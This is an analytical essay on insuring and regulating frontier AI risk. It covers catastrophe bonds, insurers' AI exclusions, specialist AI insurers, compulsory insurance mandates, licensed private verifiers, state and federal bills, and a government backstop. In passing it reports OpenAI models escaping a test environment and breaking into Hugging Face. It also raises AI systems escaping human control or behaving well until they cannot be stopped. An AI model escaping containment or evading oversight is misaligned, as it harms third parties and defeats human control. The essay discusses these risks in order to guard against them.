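Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want another four to six times that amount for taking such an uncertain risk. A developer would therefore pay 10% to 14% of the amount of cover each year. If five developers each spent $10 million a year, together they could buy roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

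Trout and colleagues also include catastrophe bonds among the tools that extreme AI risks might require, because investors have much more capital than insurers. But $500 million would cover only 0.05% of a trillion-dollar loss. At the same rates, $20 billion of cover would cost developers $2 billion to $2.8 billion a year, and few would pay that unless the law required it.

Investors already buy catastrophe bonds that cover cyberattacks, so they will accept some technological risks. Willard (2026), in *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence*, reports that the investment manager Man Group expected those bonds to withstand the arrival of Claude Mythos, Anthropic's powerful hacking model. The cyber bonds are only modest evidence that investors would buy AI bonds, because a cyberattack is much easier to define than a loss of control over AI.

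The bond has to specify what counts as a disaster. It could pay when a court awards damages, which would be accurate but slow. Payment would be quicker if it depended on a measurable event, such as an AI system acquiring more than a set amount of resources, but one reader asked whether an account held in the name of a person the AI controlled would count toward that amount. Payment could also depend on the AI industry's total losses, which would avoid arguments over blame but give each developer less reason to be careful. Another reader objected that the worst catastrophes would leave no courts or AI industry.

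The interest each developer paid would depend on an index based on independent audits, so developers with better safety practices would pay less. Investors would also form their own view of the risk, and unlike jurors or survey respondents, they would lose money if they underestimated it. Reti and Weil suggest that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, that would be a sign that the danger was greater than developers had assumed. It could equally mean that investors didn't trust the definition of a disaster. They might also be wary because a disaster, unlike most hurricanes, would probably cause AI shares to fall, so they would lose money on their bonds and shares at once. Investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, though that would add to the cost.

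Investors in a catastrophe bond have no financial reason to charge for the risk of extinction, because extinction would make their money worthless wherever they kept it. The bond's price would therefore reflect only disasters that leave investors alive. Reti and Weil expect the bonds to make extinction less likely as well, but that would happen only if the practices that earn a developer a lower rate also prevent the worst disasters.

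## Will insurers cover frontier AI?

Catastrophe bonds for AI are still a proposal, so most firms that want protection have to ask ordinary insurers. In 2026 many insurers prepared to leave AI out of their standard policies, while a few specialists began to sell cover for it. Both developments mainly concern businesses that use AI. A company whose chatbot gives customers bad advice might face claims of thousands or millions of dollars. Claims against a developer whose model helps someone attack a power grid could be thousands of times larger, and the developer can insure only a small part of them.

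### How insurers are excluding AI

Most business policies don't mention AI, so they cover harm from it by default. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). For example, a shop's general liability policy might pay if its chatbot told a customer to mix two dangerous cleaning products, even though the insurer never charged for that risk. CSIS cites an estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) is silent.

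In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms most American liability insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three versions. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Of the two narrower versions, one excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the other excludes injury and damage from a firm's products and completed work.

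The broadest form applies to harm "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as a system that learns from data and can create content or responses. Courts may have trouble applying this wording. Suppose an AI camera in a factory misses a fault, and a batch of heaters catches fire. The camera only sorts heaters into good and bad, so a court would have to decide whether that counts as creating a response. Even if it does not, the insurer could argue that the fires arose out of generative AI if an engineer had used a chatbot to draft the inspection procedure.

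W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has proposed an even broader exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI. That wording might let the insurer refuse a claim because the person suing blamed AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the injury. Other insurers cover AI but cap payouts for it at a fraction of the policy's usual limit.

More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG have all sought them. By April, state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. Approval permits insurers to use the exclusions but doesn't require them to, and AIG says it has no current plans to use them. A lawyer who handles insurance disputes told Jergler that nobody will know how common the exclusions are until customers renew their policies.

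A table by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of business policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. That proportion overstates how much AI risk is uninsured, because a business needs only one policy that covers a given loss. Theft of money, for instance, normally requires a separate crime policy whether or not AI is involved.

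### What specialist insurers sell

CSIS describes several products that cover AI explicitly:

| Seller | What it covers | Limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | An AI system that performs worse than promised | Insurer and customer agree on a target accuracy or error rate |
| Armilla | Poor performance, false output and breaches of regulations | Up to $25 million per customer |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Risks from AI agents | Up to $50 million per customer |
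| Testudo | Lawsuits over a business's use of generative AI | Aimed at medium-sized and large businesses |
| AXA XL | Tampering with training data, infringement of usage rights and breaches of the EU's AI law | Only for firms that develop or deploy their own models |
| CFC | AI risks named in seven existing kinds of policy | Introduced in June 2026 |

Insurers have little idea what a typical AI claim will cost. Air Canada paid 812 Canadian dollars because its chatbot gave a customer false information, while Google faces a $110 million defamation claim over its AI search summaries. Insurers can still limit what they pay for each claim.

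AXA XL's condition excludes the many businesses that only use ChatGPT or a similar service. Those businesses can't show an insurer how the developer trained the model, and they can't recover much from the developer. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. A firm that pays $200,000 a year and faces $30 million in injury claims could therefore recover at most $200,000 under the contract. The main developers exempt intellectual property claims from such limits. The limit also doesn't bind injured third parties, who could still sue the developer.

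Trout and colleagues believe a business could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if insurers worked together on data and standards. But they advise insurers to exclude risks they can't yet handle, such as the failure of a company that supplies the underlying model. Three such companies account for more than 80% of deployments.

### What the inspections can find

Specialist insurers differ in how closely they examine a customer's AI. Munich Re evaluated an AI tool for screening mortgages before insuring its performance. Beazley's underwriters ask customers how they govern their use of AI, an approach closer to the questionnaires that worked poorly for cyber insurers.

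AIUC, where Trout works, has built its business around a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Auditors check a company's safeguards, and testers try to make its agent leak data, invent facts or exceed its instructions. A certificate lasts a year, and testers run more tests during that time.

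Trout and colleagues want insurers to use test results instead of past claims, because AI agents change too quickly for old claims to predict losses well. They say the length of tasks an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. Suppose an agent will handle a million refund requests in a year, and in a test it wrongly pays 10 out of 10,000. If the average mistake costs $50, the insurer can expect 1,000 mistakes and $50,000 in losses. If a new version makes only two mistakes in the same test, the insurer can lower the premium before any claims arrive.

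Tests like this reveal little about catastrophes. If an agent passes all 10,000 trials, testers can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 3 times in 10,000. Suppose one request in a billion would lead it to help cause a disaster. Ten thousand random trials would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of including such a request, but a system that handles a billion requests a year would receive about one a year. Red-teaming improves the odds of finding such requests, but only ones the testers think to try.

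AIUC-1 requires safeguards against helping people make biological or chemical weapons, so it addresses more than everyday mistakes. But an audit covers a particular product, and a criminal might get the same dangerous knowledge from the underlying model through another product. An audit of a customer-service agent also can't show whether the next model its developer trains will try to escape human control.

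The people promoting these audits often have a financial interest in them. AIUC wrote the standard and sells the insurance. Its employees worked on Trout and colleagues' report with people from the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, and Moody's, which sells risk models. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic also contributed, though not every contributor endorses the whole report.

An insurer that would pay for a missed fault has good reason to inspect carefully. But some specialists sell policies on behalf of other insurers that carry the risk, as Armilla does for Lloyd's syndicates. Unless such an agent's income depends on claims, it is closer to the Manchester boiler association, which at first lost nothing when a boiler it had inspected exploded.

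### How much cover do developers have?

OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks in October 2025, according to a Financial Times report cited by CSIS. Anthropic's copyright settlement that year was five times as large. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, which arranged OpenAI's cover, said insurers did not yet have enough capacity to cover developers of frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up captive insurers instead.

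Anthropic warned in its IPO prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It also warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic questioned both the insurance industry's expertise and its capacity.

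The prospectus also describes more ordinary problems. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance did not cover the full copyright settlement and that insuring the company's directors was becoming more expensive. Anthropic has also promised to cover some of other parties' losses without limit.

Anthropic could pay for a large accident without insurance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that the company had about $131 billion on hand, more than six times Trout's upper limit for commercial insurance. Ordinary liability should therefore give it a reason to prevent a $20 billion accident, if courts would hold it responsible. But Mowshowitz also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so much of the money may be gone by the time an accident happens. Even the full $131 billion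 would cover only about an eighth of a trillion-dollar disaster.

Anthropic also told investors that delaying a model for more safety tests could hurt its competitive position. If premiums were large and fell when a developer did more testing, the savings would offset some of that harm. But a discount on $300 million of cover is unlikely to matter much to a company with $131 billion.

Victims of a developer's mistake may not be adequately insured either. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no contract with OpenAI. Afterwards, a report written with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs advised companies to check how their insurance policies define a "user". If a policy defines a user as an employee or contractor, it may not cover what a rogue agent does. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million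 of computing power for community defences, but OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its account.

### How insurers price what has never happened

Insurers without past claims data can model how a loss might occur. Suppose a life insurer covers a million customers for $100,000 each. Epidemic records and disease models suggest that the worst pandemic in 200 years would kill an extra 1.5 customers in every thousand. The insurer would need $150 million in reserve for the extra claims, and it can include the cost of holding that money in its premiums.

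Trout finds, partly from the example of Covid-19, that insurers do better with risks they have identified. Life insurers had prepared for a pandemic, but business-interruption insurers had not. Many of the latter thought their policies excluded pandemics, but some courts disagreed and made them pay.

Terrorism surprised insurers even more. Before September 2001, American business policies usually included terrorism cover at no extra charge. Insurers had largely kept this practice even after earlier attacks cost hundreds of millions of dollars. After the September attacks, the price per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. Insurers have since begun to use models of terrorist attacks, although underwriters told researchers that the results were very uncertain.

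Nuclear power is Trout's best example of insurers pricing a rare disaster well. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation. A 1975 government study had estimated once in 20,000 years. If such damage triggered full payment of a $60 million policy, the expected loss would be $150,000 a year at the insurers' rate and $3,000 at the government's. A 1992 review of actual incidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer.

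That is encouraging, but the insurers may not have understood reactors better than the government's experts did. Insurers charge more when they are uncertain, so a high premium doesn't always mean they think an accident is likely. The 1981 study also came after Three Mile Island, which may already have raised the insurers' estimates. And because insurers capped their payouts, they didn't have to estimate how much harm the worst meltdown would do.

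It is also easier to identify a risk in hindsight. Insurers knew about pandemics in 2019, just as they now know that people fear an AI catastrophe, but those covering business interruption didn't work out how a pandemic would lead to claims on their own policies. An AI insurer could make the same mistake if it modelled attacks on its customers' computers but overlooked the chance of a faulty AI model disrupting all of those customers' suppliers at once.

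### Asking insurers to imagine an AI disaster

Insurers could look for such connections by working through detailed scenarios. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose an exercise for AI modelled on the one the US Treasury runs each year for terrorism. In the Treasury's 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider with malware. Insurers receive the exact coordinates of the crash and an assumption about how long the cloud service would take to recover.

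Each insurer calculates what it would lose in a hypothetical terrorist attack and how much of the loss would fall on the government. An outside organisation combines the results, so the Treasury sees only the totals. In one scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants caused losses of more than $240 billion. All but the smallest terrorism insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% respond. Running the whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year.

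Lloyd's already organises similar exercises, but only 57 firms took part in 2023, compared with an estimated 700 or more in the Treasury's 2017 exercise. Carpenter and colleagues argue that so many insurers would be unlikely to take part without government pressure. The scenarios might also help officials find precautions worth taking immediately, even if the cost estimates are rough.

The format would be harder to use for AI, because an AI disaster might spread across the world and set off other disasters, whereas a plane crash damages known buildings. Carpenter and colleagues accept this, but point out that AI could cause familiar kinds of damage, such as losses from a cyberattack, which insurers already know how to estimate.

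Exclusions could also make the results misleading. American insurers have to offer terrorism cover, so an attack would produce large insured losses. But if most policies excluded AI, insurers could truthfully report that a $500 billion AI disaster would cost them very little. The government would have to ask about the total harm, and about what insurers would owe if courts rejected their exclusions, as some courts did in Covid-19 cases.

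Officials could set a premium by combining the cost estimates with an expert survey like the one Trout proposes for a state indemnity. They would still have to choose the scenarios, so they could miss a disaster nobody had imagined.

### Are the exclusions a sign of danger?

The exclusions may mean that insurers have noticed a danger that developers are playing down. Insurers lose their own money when they underestimate a risk, and they have reason to worry about AI. American lawsuits involving generative AI grew more than tenfold between 2021 and 2025, according to figures CSIS cites from Testudo, which sells insurance against such lawsuits. In July 2026 the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents, 11 days before OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

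Insurers may instead be excluding AI because they haven't examined its risks. In a 2025 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, most answers relied on opinion rather than data, and the association noted that insurers often don't know whether a customer uses AI. Lockton Re, a reinsurance broker, says that general liability insurers don't model or price AI risks. The wording of the exclusions also supports this reading, because the broadest ones apply both to a chatbot that writes advertisements and to an agent that controls a chemical plant. An insurer that had measured the risks would probably treat the two differently.

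An insurer can also have good reason to exclude a risk even if it is unlikely. Suppose it covers 10,000 businesses for $1 million each, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a full claim in any year. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year and will almost never pay more than $25 million. If the businesses all use the same AI model and one fault would cause them all to claim in full, the average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion about once in a thousand years. It may refuse to cover them even though no customer has become more likely to suffer a loss.

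The exclusions are therefore good evidence that insurers find AI hard to price and fear many claims at once, but weak evidence about the chance of a catastrophe. They mostly concern businesses that use AI, and the claims behind them include copyright and defamation. Insurers' willingness to cover a risk can be just as uninformative. Before 2001, they included terrorism cover at no extra charge.

Anthropic's prospectus also leaves open whether insurers will cover frontier AI. It warns about catastrophic losses, and Sellers reports that the head of cyber insurance at Liberty called that warning "a signal". But the warning came from a developer, and companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves if shareholders later sue. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays the danger down.

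CSIS argues that exclusions could restrain AI whatever insurers' reasons for them, because many businesses won't do something they can't insure. Exclusions would mainly slow businesses' use of AI, and would affect developers only indirectly, through lost sales. A blanket exclusion also wouldn't reward careful businesses, because it treats them the same as careless ones. Business spending on frontier AI grew by more than 300% in 2025, according to Trout and colleagues, but most of the exclusions came later, so the next round of renewals will be a better test of how many businesses will use AI without insurance.

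## Should the state require insurance or license private regulators?

A frontier developer has little reason to insure against a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people. A government can change that while leaving the technical work to private organizations. It can require developers to buy insurance, or it can license private bodies to inspect developers, then either require developers to pass inspection or reward those that do.

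### Insurance instead of a ban

In *Liability insurance*, Christiano (2018) suggested compulsory insurance as a compromise for technologies that are both useful and dangerous. A government would require users to insure against the harm they might do to others, instead of banning the technology. Insurers would charge less for good safety features and check their customers' backgrounds. A farmer might then insure a large crop-spraying drone cheaply, while a buyer who wouldn't explain why he wanted one might find no insurer. But the requirement would stop that buyer only if sellers checked for insurance, and it wouldn't stop him from stealing a drone or building one himself.

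Three researchers worked out a more detailed scheme for experiments on dangerous viruses. In 2012, laboratories reported making strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between mammals. Supporters said the work would help with vaccines and surveillance, while opponents feared that an accident could start a pandemic. The US government stopped funding such experiments and commissioned a study from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The study put numbers on the risk of an accident but described the benefits only in words, so officials still couldn't weigh one against the other.

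*Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) argues that officials don't need to weigh a research project's benefits against its risks. It proposes putting a price on the risk and adding it to the project's cost. The scientists who award grants already weigh uncertain benefits against costs, and could continue to do so.

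Suppose two flu projects each cost $1 million. One has a 1 in 1 million chance of starting a pandemic that does $10 trillion of harm, so its expected harm adds $10 million to its cost. The other uses a weakened strain with a 1 in 100 million chance of starting such a pandemic, which adds $100,000. Reviewers would then choose between an $11 million project and a $1.1 million one, and would fund the first only if they thought it was worth ten times as much as the second.

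Compulsory liability insurance is one way to set the price. *Beyond risk-benefit analysis* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie, 2016), an earlier version of the proposal, suggests that legislators class the research as inherently dangerous, which would make laboratories strictly liable. Liability that depends on proving negligence can fail. In 2007, poorly maintained drains at Pirbright in England caused an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, but prosecutors couldn't show that any particular party had been negligent, so governments, farmers and shoppers bore the cost.

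Insurers would want a cap on the losses they cover. When Pielke, in *How to Regulate Gain-of-Function Research*, asked reinsurance executives whether they could cover such work, they said they could, up to a loss that would threaten the insurers themselves. By his figures, Covid-19 cost 25 times the capital that the reinsurance market held in 2022.

Farquhar and colleagues accept a cap and expect a high enough one would still make laboratories suitably careful. But a cap lowers the premium that reviewers see. If the insurer's liability in the example stopped at $10 billion, the fair premium for a pandemic would fall from $10 million to $10,000, and the riskier project would look almost as cheap as the safer one.

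Alternatively, a public body could estimate the risk and charge the laboratory for all of it. The charge could also cover misuse, such as a terrorist copying a published method, where a court might never trace the harm to one laboratory. Gryphon Scientific thought the risks from misuse were at least as large as those from accidents. But public assessors lose no money when they are wrong, and laboratories would lobby them for a lower figure. For pandemics, a public charge still seems better, because an insurer whose payouts are capped can't charge for most of the harm.

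Either charge could discourage laboratories from reporting accidents and near misses. Farquhar and colleagues suggest forbidding insurers to raise premiums after a report, though that would stop insurers from using some of their best evidence to set premiums. They also suggest increasing research budgets to cover the new cost. Laboratories would still have an incentive to choose safer work, because they could spend the savings on something else.

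Pielke thinks governments should consider forbidding an experiment if no insurer would cover it. A refusal is weaker evidence of danger than this implies, because modeling the risk could cost insurers more than they would earn from such a small market.

### How to write a mandate for AI

Trout contrasts two mandates for AI. The first, which is broad and shallow, would require many developers and the businesses that use their models to carry perhaps $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm, and would let insurers write in exclusions. Trout predicts that insurers would compete for the business, exclude catastrophes and wait to see what claims came in. The largest companies would use captives, which are insurers they own themselves. The mandate would lead to many more policies but do little to improve safety.

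The second mandate would require only the few developers at the frontier to insure, and only against named catastrophes, such as a failure of critical infrastructure or an attack with a biological weapon. They would need at least about $2 billion of cover from an insurer rated highly for financial strength. Insurers could not exclude the named risks, and cover from a pure captive would not count.

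No insurer sells such a policy. After talking with insurers, Trout expects that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover, at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, but that cover would run out somewhere above $500 million. The government would therefore have to help create an insurer. Trout would encourage developers to form a mutual, which could borrow their engineers. If the developers failed to agree, regulators could make insurance companies form a joint underwriting association, a pool that shares risks no insurer wants to take alone. The association would probably charge more than a mutual, which gives developers a reason to cooperate.

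At 10% of the limit, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year. Trout thinks the leading developers could afford that, and some plainly could. But their wealth also weakens the argument that a mandate is needed to compensate victims. Anthropic could pay a $2 billion judgment without insurance, and the policy would add almost nothing to what victims of a trillion-dollar disaster could collect. For a company that rich, the benefit would have to come from the insurer's inspections and a premium that makes overconfident managers take the danger seriously now. A LessWrong post on *Foom Liability* proposes between $10 billion and $100 billion of cover for the most ambitious laboratories worldwide. That would cover more of the losses a developer might not be able to pay, but most of the range is beyond what commercial insurers can supply.

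Trout also admits that private regulation might crowd out public regulation. A government that relied on insurers for twenty years might never hire the people it would need if the insurers failed.

### Licensed regulators

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, start from two complaints about how governments regulate AI. Officials lack the skill to turn general laws into technical requirements. When they hand the job to industry standards bodies, engineers end up making choices about fairness and acceptable risk that voters should control. (Clark works at Anthropic, which the scheme would regulate.)

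Hadfield and Clark propose dividing regulation between the government and private firms. The government sets a target outcome, such as a low rate of accidents among self-driving cars. It licenses several private regulators, and every company in the field has to hire one. The regulators choose their own methods; a bank regulator, for instance, might build software that continually samples transactions. Officials audit the results and can set new targets as public priorities change. A regulator could hold licences in several countries, which might spread good methods faster than a treaty would.

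Competition is supposed to make the regulators cheaper and more inventive without making them lax. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an earlier version of the proposal, says they must not compete on how fully they achieve the public goal. A company can pick the regulator with the least burdensome inspection, but every regulator has to achieve the required outcome.

That depends on officials being able to measure the outcome, which they sometimes can. For example, anyone with the test questions can check whether a chatbot meets a Chinese technical standard that Hadfield and Clark describe. The standard requires the chatbot to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer.

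Catastrophes are too rare for officials to judge a private regulator by counting them. Suppose the government wants no more than one disaster for every 1,000 years that a developer operates, and a lax regulator lets the risk rise to ten times that level. If it oversees five developers for ten years, there is a 60% chance that no disaster will occur. Officials would have to judge the regulator's methods instead of its results, which takes much of the expertise they were hoping to hire. Hadfield and Clark say that regulatory markets won't suit every problem, and preventing rare disasters looks like one of the harder ones, unless near misses happen often enough for officials to track those instead.

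### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Hadfield and Clark would compel companies to take part, while Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would attract them by protecting them from some lawsuits. Under Ball's proposal, a government commission licenses private bodies, which publish safety standards and audit each participating developer once a year. A developer that passes can't be sued when somebody else misuses its model to cause harm. It loses this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body withdraws its certificate. The commission can close a private body that ignores violations.

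Ball's concern is that developers would be held liable when customers misuse their models. He thinks a developer could and probably should be liable if its model escaped from a test and began defrauding strangers. But the victims of a telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and he argues that intelligence has even more possible uses than a phone line, so almost any crime might count as foreseeable. Lawyers would also sue whoever had the most money. He gives the example of Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese start-up that ran on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus had harmed someone, Anthropic would have been the easiest company to sue, however little it had contributed.

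He also doubts that courts are good at the job. Juries award very different sums for similar injuries, and legal costs take much of the money. Under the government's compensation scheme for vaccine injuries, by contrast, an estimated 85% of the money reaches victims.

The comparison with phone companies is only partly convincing. Ball acknowledges that many of those industries are among the most heavily regulated in America, whereas his scheme is voluntary. A developer can also do more about misuse than a phone company. Ball's list of safeguards includes monitoring for illicit requests and making models harder to trick.

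Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, points out that shielding certified developers from liability gives them reason to do only what certification requires. Suppose a developer without the shield expects to pay victims of misuse $60 million a year, and a new $10 million monitoring system would halve that. The developer would buy the system because it would save more than it cost. With the shield, the developer would owe victims nothing, so it would buy the system only if the private standard required it. The people who write the standard therefore have to think of every worthwhile precaution themselves.

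### The bills

Fathom, a non-profit where Ball held a fellowship, turned his idea into model legislation. The licensed private bodies in that legislation, called independent verification organisations, have since appeared in several bills.

Connecticut has gone furthest toward licensing private regulators. Under a law that its governor signed on 2 June 2026, the state can license up to five verifiers in a pilot that begins in July 2027, according to CSIS. The state chooses the outcomes, and the verifiers write the tests. Participation is voluntary for companies. If someone sues over a system that has passed, the certificate counts as evidence for the company but doesn't end the case.

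A bill in Ohio would protect companies much more. A court would presume that a certified company was not liable for the kinds of harm the verifier had checked for. To overcome that presumption, a victim would need clear and convincing evidence that the company had intentionally done wrong, misled the verifier, or hidden a serious risk it discovered later. A victim who could prove only that the verifier had been careless would lose. The bill was still in committee in early August. California's version, SB 813, would also have shielded certified developers, but Weil reports that it failed in the 2026 session. Virginia is studying the idea. Illinois and New York require outside audits of frontier developers but don't license the auditors.

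In Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a bipartisan draft in June that would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a licensed verifier within a year, and again every six months, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. A successor, the FRONTIER Act, reached the House in July and kept the licensed verifiers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) described it as one of three major federal proposals, none of them law, and noted that the revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. Another of the three, the SAFE AI Act discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Ball would also leave developers open to lawsuits in many such cases, so the two proposals differ more over developers' liability when a customer deliberately misuses a model.

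Weil says some developers are open to well-designed government requirements, but this does not mean they would accept compulsory insurance. CSIS attributes the liability caps in their contracts to the lack of an insurance market that will cover liability above those caps.

### Who chooses the inspector?

Weil's main objection, published in July 2026, is that under most of these bills developers would choose and pay the bodies that certify them. He compares this to credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that issued bonds paid for the ratings and could switch agencies, so the agencies were under pressure to rate generously. A verifier that hopes a developer will hire it again has the same incentive to be lenient.

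An unsafe developer may be able to get certified by shopping around, even if every verifier is honest. Suppose there are five verifiers, and each has a 20% chance of passing an unsafe developer by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, a developer that can keep trying until one of the five passes it has a 67% chance of getting a certificate, compared with 20% if it hires only one at random.

In a report Fathom paid for, CSIS replies that nobody supervised the rating agencies, whereas verifiers would need a public licence. In Connecticut and Ohio, verifiers' staff could not work for the companies they check or own shares in them. Ohio would also cancel the legal protection of a company that lied to its verifier. An insurer that relied on a certificate would still risk its own money, so it would have reason to notice which verifiers were careless.

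The last point is the strongest. The ban on owning shares doesn't address the fee, which is what worries Weil, and Ohio's rule punishes a dishonest developer rather than a lenient verifier. The contrast with the rating agencies is also less clear-cut than CSIS suggests. Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission power to supervise them in 2006, but that was late in the housing boom, so the crisis is a poor test of what licensing can do.

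American steamboat owners paid the inspectors under the ineffective law of 1838 but not under the more successful law of 1852. However, the 1852 law also gave inspectors a definite test to apply, so paying inspectors this way may not have been the main problem with the earlier law. Shipping supports CSIS's position slightly more, because the mutual insurance clubs accept only approved surveying societies, which limits owners' ability to choose a lenient one.

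Weil would replace the verifier with insurers. The state would require developers to carry liability insurance, set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay. Insurers could hire the same experts a verifier would, and they would lose money if they trusted the wrong ones. He thinks Congress could do this by amending the FRONTIER Act. In reply to people who cite Underwriters Laboratories, which manufacturers pay to test their products, he says it earned its reputation while fire insurers were paying for its work. Today it can rely on shoppers to avoid products that might electrocute them, he says, but the people an AI system harms may never have bought anything from its developer.

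Insurers compete for customers too, and many cyber insurers settled for questionnaires even with their own capital at stake. The temptation to be lenient is greater when claims are rare. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, so the fair annual premium for $2 billion of cover is $20 million. An insurer that charges half as much will win the customer, and it has about a 90% chance of collecting $100 million over ten years without paying a claim. The executives who set the price may well retire before anyone finds out it was too low.

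A single insurer, as Trout wants, would have no competitors to undercut. But if it were a mutual, the developers would own their inspector, which sounds like a worse conflict of interest than hiring one. Sharing the cost of accidents would give members a reason to be strict with a reckless member, but much less reason to question a risk they are all taking.

Weil accepts that insurers would be no better than paid auditors at judging the most extreme risks, because insurers couldn't pay for those losses either. He would therefore require insurers to publish their assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of risks that premiums don't reflect. He also argues that precautions such as secure testing reduce both ordinary and extreme losses. This is likely for some dangers, but less likely for a system that behaves well until it can no longer be stopped.

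A government could deal with the conflict of interest more directly by assigning a verifier to each developer and paying the verifier from a common levy. Developers could then no longer shop around for a verifier, but verifiers would have less reason to improve their methods.

| Design | Who sets the standard? | Who pays for an error? | What happens to a firm that refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insured virus research (Farquhar and colleagues) | Insurers | The insurer up to a cap, then the public | It can't lawfully do the research |
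| Narrow, deep AI mandate (Trout) | One mutual or insurance pool | The insurer up to at least $2 billion, then the developer | It breaks the law |
| Insurers as verifiers (Weil) | Insurers, with the state setting minimum cover | The insurer up to its limit, then the developer | It breaks the law |
| Regulatory markets (Hadfield and Clark) | The state sets outcomes and private regulators choose methods | Victims or the developer, under ordinary liability; the regulator may lose its licence | It breaks the law |
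| Voluntary certification (Ball) | Licensed private bodies | Victims of misuse, unless the developer was at least grossly negligent | It stays open to lawsuits |
| Connecticut's pilot | The state sets outcomes and verifiers write tests | The developer, if a court still finds it liable | It has no certificate to show a court |

### A government backstop

All these designs leave some losses that no private party could pay. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop modelled on the one for nuclear power. Each developer's own cover would pay first, then a pool funded by the whole industry, then the federal government. The first layer might be about $500 million and the second some tens of billions, figures CSIS cites from Trout and colleagues.

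CSIS would do this in stages. The government would first collect reports of AI accidents, because without them it can't tell how large the layers should be or whether it needs a backstop. Congress would also have to define in advance which events qualify. The drug company Merck spent years fighting its insurers over $1.4 billion of losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, because its policies excluded acts of war, before they settled in January 2024.

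One argument for a backstop is the economic damage that could follow a disaster. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophe with only $100 billion of direct damage could reduce economic output by several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about whether insurers can cover AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some AI claims. CSIS answers that if they are right, nobody would ever use the backstop and it would cost nothing.

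A government promise to cover losses above a set amount could bring back the moral hazard that insurance inspections were supposed to control, even before anyone makes a claim. Suppose an accident would cost $100 billion, with developers together paying the first $20 billion and the government the rest. A precaution costing $200 million a year would cut the yearly chance of the accident from 1% to 0.5%. This would save society $500 million a year in expected harm but save the developers only $100 million. They would therefore skip the precaution, although they would take it if they had to pay the whole $100 billion.

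Charging for the backstop helps only if the charge depends on the risk, because a flat fee would be the same with or without the precaution. A fee of $800 million without the precaution and $400 million with it would restore the full $500 million saving. But to set such a fee, the government would have to know which developers were being careful, and officials' lack of that knowledge was the main reason for turning to insurers and private regulators.

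The effect also depends on how much developers could have paid. If $20 billion in losses would bankrupt them anyway, the backstop compensates victims without making developers any less careful. But a $20 billion threshold would relieve a developer as rich as Anthropic of losses above that amount that it could have paid itself. A higher threshold has a different weakness. Farquhar and colleagues point out that nuclear operators don't have to set aside their shares of the industry pool in advance. Under the same arrangement, AI developers might owe their shares just after a disaster had frightened off their customers and investors.
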